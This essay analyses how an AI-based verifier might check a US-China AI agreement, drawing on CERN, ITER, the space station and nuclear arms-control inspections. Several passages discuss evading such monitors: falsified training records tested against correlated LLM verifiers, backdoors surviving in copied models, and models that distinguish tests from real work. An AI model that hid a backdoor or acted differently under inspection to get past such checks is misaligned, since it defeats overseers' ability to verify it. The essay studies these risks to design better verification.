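The facilities always had some military stakes. Rockets that can put a crew into orbit have much in common with missiles that can deliver a warhead. The United States brought Russia into the space station in 1993 partly to keep Russian rocket engineers from selling their skills abroad, and it obtained Russia's promise to respect international limits on missile exports. Fusion reactors use tritium, which also boosts nuclear warheads, and materials that withstand a reactor's radiation can be useful in weapons.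 Rosatom, which supervises ITER's magnet, also helps run Russia's nuclear weapons complex and supplies the army with conventional arms, according to RUSI's *Rosatom is a Military Supplier*.

The members dealt with this by keeping the joint work separate from military work. CERN avoids military research. Article 20 of the ITER agreement lets members use whatever they receive through the project only for peaceful purposes and forbids them to pass it on for use in weapons, but they may use what they develop independently as they like. America, Russia and China can therefore all run nuclear weapons laboratories while they build a reactor together. The station agreement also reserves the station for peaceful purposes, but each partner decides what counts as peaceful in its own modules.

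A fusion project can exclude weapons work and still produce an equally useful reactor. An AI verifier has to examine militarily sensitive work, because the most advanced AI projects, which the agreement is meant to cover, are also the ones with the greatest military value.

### What a state could gain by cheating

If a verifier fails, one member may lose far more than the others. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how AI might give a state a lasting military lead, either by producing a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a rival's infrastructure or by finding the submarines and mobile launchers on which the rival's nuclear deterrent depends. Nobody knows whether AI will do either, but a government that thinks it might has a strong reason to cheat.

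An effective verifier can also cause a member to leave. A state that has decided to break the agreement has a reason to withdraw before the next inspection exposes it, or to stop the verifier from working.

A simple model shows how much the stakes matter. Let G be what a state gains if it cheats undetected, L what it loses if caught, and p the probability of detection. On average, cheating pays if

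(1 − p)G > pL

so the prospect of detection deters it only when

p > G/(G + L)

The values below are purely illustrative.

| Gain if undetected (G) | Loss if caught (L) | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | more than 10% |
| 9 | 9 | more than 50% |
| 9 | 1 | more than 90% |
| 9 | 81 | more than 10% |

Even a poor verifier is good enough when cheating brings little gain and the penalty is severe, but a good one may fail when cheating might bring a lasting lead and the penalty is mild. The parties could in principle offset a large gain with a large penalty, as the last row shows, but there is a limit to how severely one nuclear power can punish another.

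The probability of detection, p, should count only violations found in time. Daley points out that if monitors discover a forbidden training run only after the state has trained and copied the model, they have provided information but no warning. If a verifier eventually finds 95 per cent of violations, but only half of those before the model is finished, and late discovery brings no penalty, then p is 47.5 per cent. This is more than enough in the first row of the table but far too low in the third.

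A state that already plans to leave the agreement also has less to lose by cheating. If the only penalty is that the agreement collapses, the state can cheat until someone notices and lose nothing it still wanted.

### The case against AI arms control

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) want the United States to reject such agreements. They argue that American law would force American companies to comply, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies didn't. They also think China is behind in both models and chips, so anything that slows everyone down helps it catch up. They would rather deny China and its allies advanced chips and chipmaking tools for as long as possible.

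The first argument assumes that an agreement would require trusting China's word, but a verifier is supposed to make that trust unnecessary. The argument therefore depends heavily on the further claim that verification is almost impossible. The reason given is that the same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. This is a strong objection to policing how states use their models, but a weaker one to limiting training, since a large training run occupies thousands of chips for months.

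Their alternative also depends on knowing where chips are and who uses them. Dodge and Hochberg concede that present controls leak, and cite a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. If Washington can't track its own exports, it is unlikely to be able to count the chips in China under a treaty. But some of the methods it would need to close the leaks, as Dodge and Hochberg want it to, would also help verify a treaty.

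As historical support, they cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles between the world wars and say the Soviet Union had an extremely poor record of keeping arms agreements. Versailles fits the model well, but it shows something slightly different from what they need. The other governments already knew of the German violations and lacked the will to act, so a better verifier would have given them no new information. In the model's terms, p was high but L was close to zero, and when L is zero, no probability of detection below 100 per cent is enough.

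Daley's objection is harder to answer, because it doesn't assume that anyone is dishonest. He supposes that a large enough lead in AI might prove decisive and permanent. A government that expected to gain such a lead would hurt itself by giving its rival early warning, so it would have no reason to sign. Some Cold War agreements rested partly on parity, since each side could destroy the other, and Daley doubts that an AI race would provide a similar basis. He thinks reciprocal monitoring is plausible where both sides expect the race to continue, neither expects a small lead to last, and the harm from an emergency effort to catch up would outweigh the benefit of secrecy.

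### The case that high stakes make agreement possible

States seldom accept intrusive inspection over things that don't matter to them. From 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors into their missile bases because the missiles were dangerous to both. On this view, the low stakes at CERN, ITER and the International Space Station explain why they never needed anything like a verifier, but are weak evidence about whether rivals could agree on one.

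Hendrycks and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. A state that tries to build overwhelmingly powerful AI threatens its rivals, because it could dominate them if it keeps control of the system and endanger everyone if it loses control. The rivals would therefore try to stop it, first by spying, then by secretly corrupting its training runs or attacking the power and cooling of its data centres, and as a last resort with missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

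If they are right, the leader in Daley's example cannot freely choose between sharing its lead and keeping it, because the rival may wreck the project first. The leader could then use inspection to show that its ordinary commercial data centres are no threat and shouldn't be attacked. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, as a speculative but increasingly plausible idea, that AI verifiers could carry out the inspections. In the model, the threat of sabotage lowers G and raises L.

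Fear of losing control lowers G further. Suppose that a secret project worth 9 to a state has a 10 per cent chance of escaping its control. The expected gain is 0.9 × 9, or 8.1, minus a tenth of what the state would lose if the project escaped. If it would lose 81, the expected gain is zero, and the state has no reason to cheat even if nobody is watching.

This only works if governments believe it, and Hendrycks and colleagues are pessimistic about that. They think officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. They consider a voluntary halt implausible and say that states will break treaties that aren't backed by the threat of force. Their argument therefore supports verification between rivals who threaten each other, whereas people usually cite CERN as a model of cooperation.

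The threat of sabotage may also lead a state to refuse the inspections meant to prevent it. A rival can attack a project only if it knows where the project is, and a verifier that reports a violation at a particular data centre reveals that location. The parties could have the verifier report only that a violation had occurred somewhere, but that would make it harder for an honest state to clear up a mistake.

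The agreements the two governments have reached so far fit either view. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, judged that the most significant result of the official talks was the understanding in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons. The two presidents agreed to this even though the stakes were extremely high, but the agreement didn't require either country to accept inspections.

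The two positions are perhaps less opposed than they look, because much depends on what each government expects. Rivals who are close together, or unsure who is ahead, both have reason to fear a surprise. If one becomes confident that it has a decisive lead, only fear of sabotage or of its own AI is likely to keep it in the agreement. That is a reason to negotiate early and to make the agreement hard to leave.

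### Making it costly to leave

ITER's exit rules would only partly suit an AI verifier. A member that gives notice leaves ITER at the end of the following financial year, one to two years later. At their recent rate of growth, AI time horizons would lengthen between tenfold and a hundredfold in that time. A verifier's members would want a much shorter notice period, with inspections continuing until it ends. A state determined to race could still lock the inspectors out, though its rival would then know that something was wrong. A debt for construction costs helps hold ITER together, but it would not deter a government that thought it was about to win a lasting military lead.

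Mutual dependence like the space station's would give the parties a stronger reason to stay, if they could reproduce it. Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches for AI projects. They also describe chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a fresh cryptographic signature, although they propose these mainly to stop smuggling. If the chips in every large data centre needed signatures from both the US and Chinese governments, a state that left would lose much of its computing power at once. But each government could also shut down the other's banks and hospitals. Russia and the United States accepted that kind of dependence for a laboratory with a crew of about seven, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China accepting it for a large part of its economy. A state that made its own chips could also leave the signature requirement out of some of them.

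A milder arrangement would make inspection strictly reciprocal: any state that shut out its rival's inspectors would lose its own access the same day. Losing access should matter a good deal to a government unsure whether it is ahead, but very little to one sure it is winning.

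## How results are checked and who acts on them

The risk of being caught deters a government only if it expects others to believe the verifier's reports and act on them. Physicists have a well-tested way to decide whether to believe a surprising result, but they seldom have to punish anyone over it.

### How physicists settle a result

The Large Hadron Collider's two general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS, belong to separate collaborations of more than 3,000 physicists each. They look for the same particles with different equipment. To measure muons, which are heavier relatives of the electron, ATLAS uses huge ring-shaped magnets around the outside, while CMS uses one powerful coil. Grannis and Montgomery note in *Motivation for Two Detectors at a Particle Physics Collider* (2023) that most colliders since about 1980 have had at least two general-purpose detectors despite the cost, because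 physicists wanted competition and a way to verify discoveries.

Most of the examples come from the Tevatron, an American collider whose detectors were called CDF and DØ. In 2008 DØ published the discovery of a new particle. A year later CDF found what should have been the same particle, but measured it as nearly 2 per cent lighter, a difference far larger than either team's margin of error. A third experiment, at CERN, agreed with CDF. DØ never found its mistake, but it conceded that people should disregard its result.

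Physicists also set a very high statistical threshold, called "five sigma", for claiming a discovery: chance alone would have to produce so strong a signal less than about once in 3.5 million tries (Junk and Lyons, 2020, *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results*). Many teams settle their method of analysis before they look at the answer, so that they can't adjust it to get the answer they hope for.

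Each collaboration then looks for faults in its own work. At CMS, a committee of about three people reviews an analysis, and any member of the collaboration can question the people who did it at a meeting announced two weeks ahead. Everyone who will sign the paper can comment on the draft. The paper goes to a journal only after these steps, and the journal sends it to anonymous referees.

The discovery of the Higgs boson shows the method working well. On 4 July 2012, ATLAS and CMS each reported a new particle at about five sigma, ATLAS at around 126 GeV (a unit of particle mass) and CMS at around 125 GeV. CERN (2012) still called the results preliminary. A fault in one detector's electronics could not have produced the other's signal, so their agreement was much stronger evidence than either result alone.

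Two detectors at one collider are not completely independent, though. Junk and Lyons warn that replications often share sources of error even when the data, equipment and people are separate. They describe a false result that other experiments had apparently confirmed.

### The neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

In 2011, the OPERA detector, under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, timed neutrinos that had travelled about 730 kilometres through rock from CERN. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) reported that the neutrinos arrived 60.7 nanoseconds sooner than light would have, on a journey of about 2.4 milliseconds. The combined uncertainty was about 10 nanoseconds, which made this a six-sigma result, above the threshold for a discovery.

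After months of looking for an error, the team presented the measurement at a public seminar on 23 September 2011, posted the paper online and asked other physicists to examine it. In November it repeated the experiment with much shorter pulses from CERN and measured about 20 more neutrinos. According to CERN, these also seemed to arrive early.

That December, the team began re-measuring the delay in an 8.3-kilometre optical fibre that carried the time signal underground. The delay was 73 nanoseconds longer than in 2006 and 2007. By mid-February 2012 they had traced the difference to a badly connected cable. They also found a clock that ran slightly fast, which had shifted the result in the opposite direction. With both faults corrected, the neutrinos were 6.5 nanoseconds early, within the margin of error.

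Neighbouring experiments confirmed the explanation. ICARUS, which had its own timing system, had detected seven neutrinos from CERN, and in March it reported that none had travelled faster than light. Muons from cosmic rays sometimes passed through both OPERA and another detector 160 metres away. Records of these muons showed that OPERA's timing had shifted in August 2008 and shifted back in December 2011, when someone reconnected the cable. On 8 June 2012, eight and a half months after the seminar, four experiments reported neutrino speeds consistent with that of light.

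The five-sigma rule did not catch this error, because the rule guards against chance and a loose cable causes the same error every time. The original 16,000 neutrinos and the 20 extra ones were all timed through the same faulty connection. Seven neutrinos timed by a different clock were better evidence because they did not depend on it.

Public scrutiny probably helped too. Outsiders sent useful suggestions, and the publicity gave everyone a reason to keep looking. But nobody could have found a loose connector by reading the paper. The people who solved the problem had access to the cable or ran a separate detector.

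### Why a verdict on a rival is harder

Physicists could wait until June because nothing urgent depended on the speed of neutrinos. A forbidden training run might take only a few months, so a state that prolonged a dispute for eight and a half months could finish training the model before the dispute was settled. The inspecting party also could not post the evidence online and ask for help, because the evidence would consist of the other side's training records.

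OPERA's physicists also wanted to find their mistake. A government accused of breaking an agreement has a reason to dispute even a correct verdict, and its accuser may have a reason to stand by a wrong one. DØ withdrew its claim without having found an error in it, and it is hard to imagine a foreign ministry doing the same with an accusation.

A false verdict could do more harm than a false discovery in physics, which embarrasses a few hundred researchers. It could lead a state to abandon the agreement or to sabotage a data centre that was doing nothing wrong. The parties therefore have to decide in advance how sure they need to be.

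### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Inspectors could have visited the site of a suspicious tremor, but they might also have used the visit to spy. Daley recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. The talks failed, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required such inspections.

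Neither number came from a seismologist. Suppose that 50 tremors a year looked suspicious, that five of them were secret tests, and that inspectors chose at random which to visit. Three visits would catch at least one test about 28 per cent of the time, and seven visits about 55 per cent. Scientists can calculate these percentages, but whether either is high enough depends on what a cheat stands to gain and lose, and on how much risk a government will accept.

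Genuine technical doubts can also serve political ends. A nuclear bomb exploded in a large underground cavity produces a weaker seismic signal, so a state could in principle hide a test this way. Opponents of a test ban assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be and what would happen to a state that was caught. Both sides had real evidence, but it did not settle the dispute.

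Daley expects the same argument over AI. The parties would have to agree on the smallest undeclared training run the verifier must detect, and on how reliably and how soon it must do so. Opponents of the agreement could present every conceivable way of evading it as proof that verification is impossible. Better instruments would narrow the argument, but someone would still have to decide how much doubt is acceptable.

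### Ten false alarms a day

A verifier would make far more judgements than the inspectors of 1963, so even a tiny error rate matters. If it audits 10,000 records a day and wrongly reports a violation in 0.1 per cent of honest ones, it will raise about ten false alarms a day. Two governments that distrust each other could not treat every alarm as a crisis, so they would probably start to ignore them and might then miss a real violation.

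One remedy is to copy CERN and have two verifiers examine every record. If each has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent and their errors are independent, both will wrongly flag the same record once in a million audits, or once in 100 days at 10,000 audits a day. But if each catches 90 per cent of violations, both will flag only 81 per cent of them. Rules that don't require both verifiers to agree trade off false alarms and missed violations differently.

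| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms | Violations caught |
|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 10 a day | 90% |
| Both of two verifiers | 1 in 100 days | 81% |
| Either of two verifiers | About 20 a day | 99% |
| At least two of three verifiers | About 1 in 33 days | 97% |

Requiring two of three computers to agree looks best, and the sealed audit room that Cankaya proposes would include a third party's computer. But both governments would have to accept the third party, whose computer would determine the result whenever theirs disagreed.

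The drop from 90 to 81 per cent matters more when the whole violation would show up in a single record. If a cheat has to falsify many records, random audits give the verifiers many chances to find a false one.

A stricter threshold would also reduce false alarms. At the physicists' five-sigma standard, one verifier would raise about one false alarm a year. But it would miss more violations, because evidence that was strong but not overwhelming would not trigger an alarm. Physicists can accept missing a signal at first, because a real particle will still be there when they have collected more data.

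Two teams at the Tevatron used weak evidence in another way, by combining their data. Neither team alone could claim to have observed a rare process that produces single top quarks, but together their data gave clear evidence of it. Two verifiers could likewise pool their suspicions before giving a verdict. Pooling works for physicists because neither team wants to hide a result, but a state that controlled one verifier could have it report no suspicion and so lower the combined total.

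The chance that an alarm is correct also depends on how common cheating is. If one audited record a day contained a real violation, only about 8 per cent of a single verifier's alarms would be correct, compared with almost 99 per cent of the alarms on which two independent verifiers agreed. If a real violation occurred only once in 100 days, slightly fewer than half of the joint alarms would be correct. Two governments with different opinions of each other's honesty could therefore interpret the same alarm quite differently, even if both understood the statistics.

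### Whether two verifiers would make separate mistakes

All the figures for more than one verifier assume that the verifiers' errors are independent. Errors at ATLAS and CMS come reasonably close to being independent because different people built the two detectors in different ways. AI models from different companies often learn from much the same text by similar methods, and recent measurements suggest that they make many of the same mistakes.

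*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had made them.

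Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses to a prompt. Each was right more than 90 per cent of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

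Adding more models helps surprisingly little. If n models have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models that judged whether one sentence followed from another. By this formula, the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong.

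Kohli's panel included Chinese models from Alibaba and DeepSeek as well as American ones, and every pair had positively correlated errors. So a verifier built in China and another built in the United States would not necessarily make independent errors. Their errors might be even more correlated if one country's models had learned from the other's outputs.

Other tasks give similar results. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of answers right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

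Correlation can ruin the calculation for two verifiers. If each has a false-alarm rate of p, the chance that both wrongly flag the same record is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If p is 0.1 per cent and ρ is 0, the two verifiers would raise one joint false alarm every 100 days. If ρ is 0.01, they would raise one every nine days. If ρ is 0.56, they would raise between five and six a day, so the second verifier would remove less than half of the false alarms.

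That last figure may be too pessimistic. Hossain and colleagues measured the correlation in models that were wrong about 8 per cent of the time, and nobody knows whether it would be as high in verifiers that erred once in a thousand audits. If errors coincided 7.7 times as often as chance predicts, as in that test, joint false alarms would occur once every 13 days. None of these studies used training logs. A verifier that answers a few narrow questions might share fewer mistakes with its counterpart than a general judge of prose does.

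Missed violations are probably the more serious problem, because a state can look for them by testing falsified records on its own verifier. If each verifier misses 10 per cent of violations independently, a record that gets past one has a 10 per cent chance of getting past the other. If their misses have a correlation of 0.56, the chance is about 60 per cent. A state could then use its own verifier to find falsified records that its rival's would probably miss, even if the rival had kept its model secret.

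The parties could look for models that fail in different ways. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and smaller ones that anyone can download, but the smaller models were right just 66 per cent of the time. Using a different kind of instrument for the second check seems more promising. *Verification for International AI Governance* recommends combining tools so that each covers the weaknesses of others. For example, a language model might misread a training log, but a power meter's reading does not depend on the log, just as ICARUS's clock did not depend on OPERA's cable.

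### Councils that decide budgets

Even if the verifiers' errors were independent, someone would have to decide what to do about an alarm. The governing bodies of CERN, ITER and the International Space Station were set up to make other decisions, such as approving budgets, choosing programmes and appointing directors.

CERN's council settles most questions by simple majority, though in practice it tries to reach consensus. ITER's council must be unanimous on the most important questions, such as whether to extend the agreement. On other questions it seeks consensus and, if that fails, weights each member's vote by its contribution. The space station's partners also aim for consensus, but NASA chairs their main board and can decide if they don't agree in time.

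None of these rules would suit a verifier shared by the United States and China. With two members, a majority requires both votes, so the accused state could always block a finding. Weighted votes would let the state that had paid more decide, and a chairman's casting vote would favor whichever state held the chair. Adding members would help only if they were willing to vote against a superpower.

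CERN's convention lets two thirds of the member states expel one that fails to meet its essential obligations. But the most likely failure is an unpaid contribution, which anyone can confirm from the accounts. CERN's nearest equivalent to an inspectorate is a committee of independent experts who compare each experiment's progress with agreed milestones. According to *Governance of LHC collaborations* (Wells, 2022), they report deviations to the experiment, CERN's management and the experiment's funding agencies so that these can take countermeasures. An experiment may object to such a report but, unlike a state, has no military force to back its objection.

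### What should happen after an alarm

Daley suggests that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what its consequences will be, and that they have a rapid way to challenge suspicious activity. A workable procedure might go like this:

1. Before the agreement takes effect, the parties list the records that count as evidence and the response to each kind of breach.
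2. When one verifier flags a record, a second examines the same record within hours, and inspectors compare both verdicts with readings from a different kind of instrument.
3. If the suspicion remains, the inspected party pauses the work in question, preserves its records and has a few days to explain them.
4. A panel of people whom both governments trust hears any appeal and reports its finding, with its degree of confidence, by a fixed date.
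5. Each government decides how to respond. Daley's examples of graduated consequences include closer inspection and the suspension of access to each other's markets.

The pause in step 3 removes the advantage of delay, but it also burdens an honest state. A government might accept a few mistaken pauses a year, but it would certainly not accept ten a day.

People should make the last two decisions because they involve more than reading records. A breach may be an engineer's mistake, or a small violation that a government would rather settle quietly. An automatic penalty would apply even in these cases, and anyone able to cause a false alarm could use it to start a conflict.

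Giving the inspected party a veto would disable most of this procedure. In Cankaya's audit room, that party's computer can already block a guilty verdict by disagreeing, but the disagreement automatically starts an investigation. If the investigation also needed the party's consent, any state could block a finding against itself.

The inspecting party could abuse the same rule by raising alarms just to see its rival's records. A yearly limit on investigations would discourage this, but the two governments would then be arguing over the number, as in the earlier dispute over three or seven inspections. One false alarm every 100 days is three to four a year, so honest mistakes alone would exceed Khrushchev's quota of three.

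A veto is less harmful at the final step because, although neither government can force the other to accept a penalty, either can close its own markets or suspend its own commitments once the panel has reported. The panel could split evenly along national lines, so its rules should require it to publish a divided finding by the deadline. If it had to stay silent until everyone agreed, the accused government would regain its veto.

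The panel would be a poor substitute for the public review that OPERA's result received. A handful of people would replace thousands of critics, and nobody outside could tell whether they had made a mistake. Independent duplication transfers much better. Two verifiers can examine the same record in a sealed room within hours, and neither government has to publish anything or rely on a machine the other built. But duplication is useful only if the second verifier can avoid the first one's mistakes, which is far from certain when both are language models.

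## Arms-control and satellite precedents compared

Since the 1990s, arms-control specialists have worked on how to examine one party's secrets on another's behalf, sometimes together with specialists from a rival state. CERN, ITER and the space station have never had to do this. Whether the arms-control projects are better precedents depends on four features of an AI verifier that have caused most of the trouble so far: it reads secrets, a rival may have tampered with its parts, it soon goes out of date, and a state could gain a great deal by deceiving it.

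### A box for measuring warhead plutonium

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, began the Trilateral Initiative. Both countries had more plutonium than their shrinking arsenals needed, and the IAEA was to confirm that the surplus never went back into weapons. But some of the plutonium was still in warhead components, and converting it into unclassified shapes could have taken decades. *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (Shea, 2001) says that the parties considered every possible way of measuring the components and found that each could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data.

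They chose to put an information barrier between the measurements and the inspectors. It works roughly like this:

1. The inspected party puts a sealed container into a shielded chamber and closes the door.
2. One instrument counts the neutrons coming from the container, and another measures the energies of its gamma rays.
3. A computer inside the shielding uses these readings to work out how much plutonium there is and of what kind.
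4. The computer compares the results with agreed thresholds, which are not secret.
5. Lights on the outside turn green or red. Inspectors see nothing else.

If anyone opens a door during a measurement, a separate security system shuts the equipment down. *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021) reports that indicator lights showed whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than a set amount.

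The thresholds have to stay fixed. If inspectors could choose a new one for each measurement, they could keep halving the range, and ten answers would narrow a mass between 0 and 10 kilograms to within about 10 grams. An AI verifier that reports whether a training run stayed below a limit would have the same weakness if the limit could change, because each new limit would reveal more about the size of the run.

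### Who handles the device last

The inspected party has to certify such a box (confirm that it leaks nothing), and the inspectors have to authenticate it (confirm that it reports accurately). Either task is fairly easy alone, according to *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012). But each side wants to be the last to examine the device in private, because the inspected party could use that chance to rig the lights and the inspectors could use it to hide a transmitter inside.

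The Trilateral Initiative never fully solved this. Each country was to manufacture the devices for its own sites, which left the IAEA to authenticate them, a task Shea called its most challenging. Having the IAEA supply the devices would have been no easier because, as Mayhew explains, the host country would have examined them by undisclosed methods and might have rejected one without giving a reason or even returning it. The three parties agreed they would have to design, build, test and authenticate the equipment together, but the project ended before they settled how.

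To give both sides confidence, MacArthur and his colleagues at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory propose that they develop the device together and that the host certify several identical copies. The inspectors then pick one copy at random for the inspection and at least one more to take home and examine as they like.

Suppose there are ten copies, and the inspectors choose one to use and another to take home. The host's best strategy is to rig five, which gives it a 28 per cent chance that the inspectors will use a rigged copy and take home a clean one. If they take three home, its best chance falls to about 13 per cent. It can't fall below 10 per cent, however many they take home, because a host that rigs a single copy has a one in ten chance that the inspectors will choose that copy to use.

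A random draw works because a rigged copy differs from a clean one. Copies of an AI model are all the same, so if a backdoor got in during training, the copy the inspectors took home would have the same backdoor as the one left in service. A random draw would help with the computers and sensors around the model, but hashes already show whether two copies of the model match.

MacArthur and colleagues also want each side to refuse any "black box", meaning a part of the device that it doesn't fully understand. A language model breaks this rule because neither side fully understands it. MacArthur and colleagues also assume that both governments are committed to the agreement, but an AI verifier would have to work even if one were not.

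### The demonstration at Sarov

The Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002. By Shea's later account, elections had changed the leadership of the United States and Russia, and the new governments decided to "call it a success, and walk away". American and Russian laboratories continued the work without the IAEA. In June 2009 Russian scientists demonstrated a complete prototype at Sarov, home to one of Russia's nuclear weapons laboratories.

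The American observers never saw the device in person. *AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) describes how it stood in a secure area while the Americans sat in a conference room with a telephone. Each afternoon they watched a video of the morning's measurements. To check that the video was genuine, they gave the Russians unpredictable objects, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for them on the screen. They also telephoned to ask the operators to smile and wave at the camera, and once chose which plutonium sample to measure next.

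The device was right every time, showing three green lights for 3.5 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium and the correct pattern for samples that were too small or of the wrong grade. It also shut itself down when the operators opened a door or cut the power.

This was good evidence that the device worked, but weaker evidence that nobody had rigged it. Grooves in the sides of the test containers signalled to the device that the contents were not secret and that it could display full results. A rigged device could have given correct results for grooved containers and false ones for smooth containers. The Russians filled in the grooves for one measurement, to imitate a secret item, but a more sophisticated device could have used some other sign to recognise the test. An AI model that can distinguish a test from real work poses the same difficulty.

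The IAEA would still have had to authenticate the device for itself. The parties had developed the method only for plutonium, not uranium. They had no official cost estimate, though an unofficial one was $10 million a year. They also had not agreed on when material would count as permanently out of military use.

The project took thirteen years to get from launch to demonstration, and plutonium did not change in that time. The parties to an AI agreement could not count on the technology staying the same for that long. Countries also had less temptation to cheat than it might appear, because each would have decided for itself which plutonium to submit and could have left out any it wanted to keep for weapons. An AI verifier, however, has to examine the projects that a state would most like to leave out.

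### What two allies found difficult

Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007, the first of its kind between a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them. Their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes a battery-powered information barrier that they designed together from standard electronic components. The barrier checks whether the ratio of two kinds of plutonium is above an agreed threshold. The two countries tested it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, improved its accuracy and tested it again in 2014.

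The designers wrote the software twice, once in a language that is easy to read and once in a language much closer to machine instructions, to learn which version would be easier to authenticate. The builders of an AI verifier would not have this choice, because nobody writes a model's weights and there is no more readable version of them. In 2015 the two governments still described their device as a research tool that would be challenging to use in a real inspection.

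Participants in exercises to verify warhead dismantlement had more trouble with people than with electronics. In December 2010, Norwegians played inspectors from an imaginary country visiting a British nuclear weapons site. For security reasons, the hosts withheld the building plans and would not discuss how they had made the containers for warheads. They also used terms the inspectors misunderstood. The Norwegians could not judge whether their seals and detectors would work, or whether the hosts could "spoof" a measurement, and they left with an incomplete picture of the site. An American–British exercise at about the same time also showed how easily inspectors and hosts can lose confidence in the process, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*.

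These were close allies with nothing to gain by cheating, and they could still leave each other in doubt. So an AI verifier will often find records that look suspicious only because an honest government has withheld something or used a word differently.

Norway and the United Kingdom distinguish trust from confidence, and the distinction applies well to rivals. A government may have little trust in another and still be confident of detecting cheating. It may also get on so well with the other side that it mistakes trust for evidence.

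### Rival inspectors at a missile factory

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of American and Soviet missiles. The two countries checked each other's compliance directly, without a neutral body or a shared device. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched what came out of the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, 2026).

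Workers at Votkinsk had assembled both the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. To tell which one was in a closed railcar, the Americans brought in their own X-ray machine, CargoScan, which was big enough for a train to pass through. It measured the length and diameter of the missile's second stage. According to an official American history on the Federation of American Scientists website, Soviet engineers laid the foundation and built the railway spur and a shielding wall. Soviet officials had to approve the machine's documents, equipment and procedures before anyone could use it.

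That approval nearly failed. American experts declared the scanner ready in January 1990, a year and a half after the inspectors had arrived. The Soviets raised concerns about the storage of its magnetic tapes, the operating procedures and X-ray safety. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile reached the gate, and the Soviets would not let it be scanned. It stood in a building in the American compound for more than a week, under constant watch, until Soviet officials announced they were taking it away. Two more missiles left the same day without being scanned. The American secretary of state protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and experts from both countries spent five days at the plant working out changes. The scanner was in use by the end of the month, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* calls the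 crisis a rare low point in the treaty's history.

CargoScan avoided the hardest part of the plutonium box problem because the Americans had built the machine and ran it themselves, so they did not have to rely on anything from a Soviet factory. The Soviets only had to make sure that it was safe and revealed no more than the treaty allowed. Cankaya's proposal to let each government bring its own computer into a sealed room follows the same principle.

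The American inspectors also had a fallback. While they could not use the scanner, they measured the railcars by hand, and the Soviets opened the first missile's canister for them to look inside. If a state refused to let an AI verifier read its training logs, the nearest equivalent fallback would be for foreign experts to read them, which is what the verifier is meant to prevent.

Missiles are also easier to recognise than training runs. An SS-20's dimensions stayed the same from year to year, so the scanner did not need updating to recognise it, and changing the missile's software would have done little to disguise it as an SS-25.

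The INF Treaty's inspectors left in 2001. NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* records that the United States was complaining of Russian violations by 2013 at the latest and withdrew in 2019. An X-ray machine at one factory gate can't find missiles that a state makes somewhere else, just as an AI verifier in a declared data centre can't detect what a state runs in an undeclared one.

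### Who has run inspections

*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) analysed 99 verification mechanisms from 31 arms-control agreements, using a database at Uppsala University. In agreements between two states, the states themselves ran 58 of the 61 mechanisms, as they did at Votkinsk. In agreements with more members, the states ran only 53 per cent, bodies set up by the treaties ran 26 per cent, and existing outside bodies ran the other 21 per cent.

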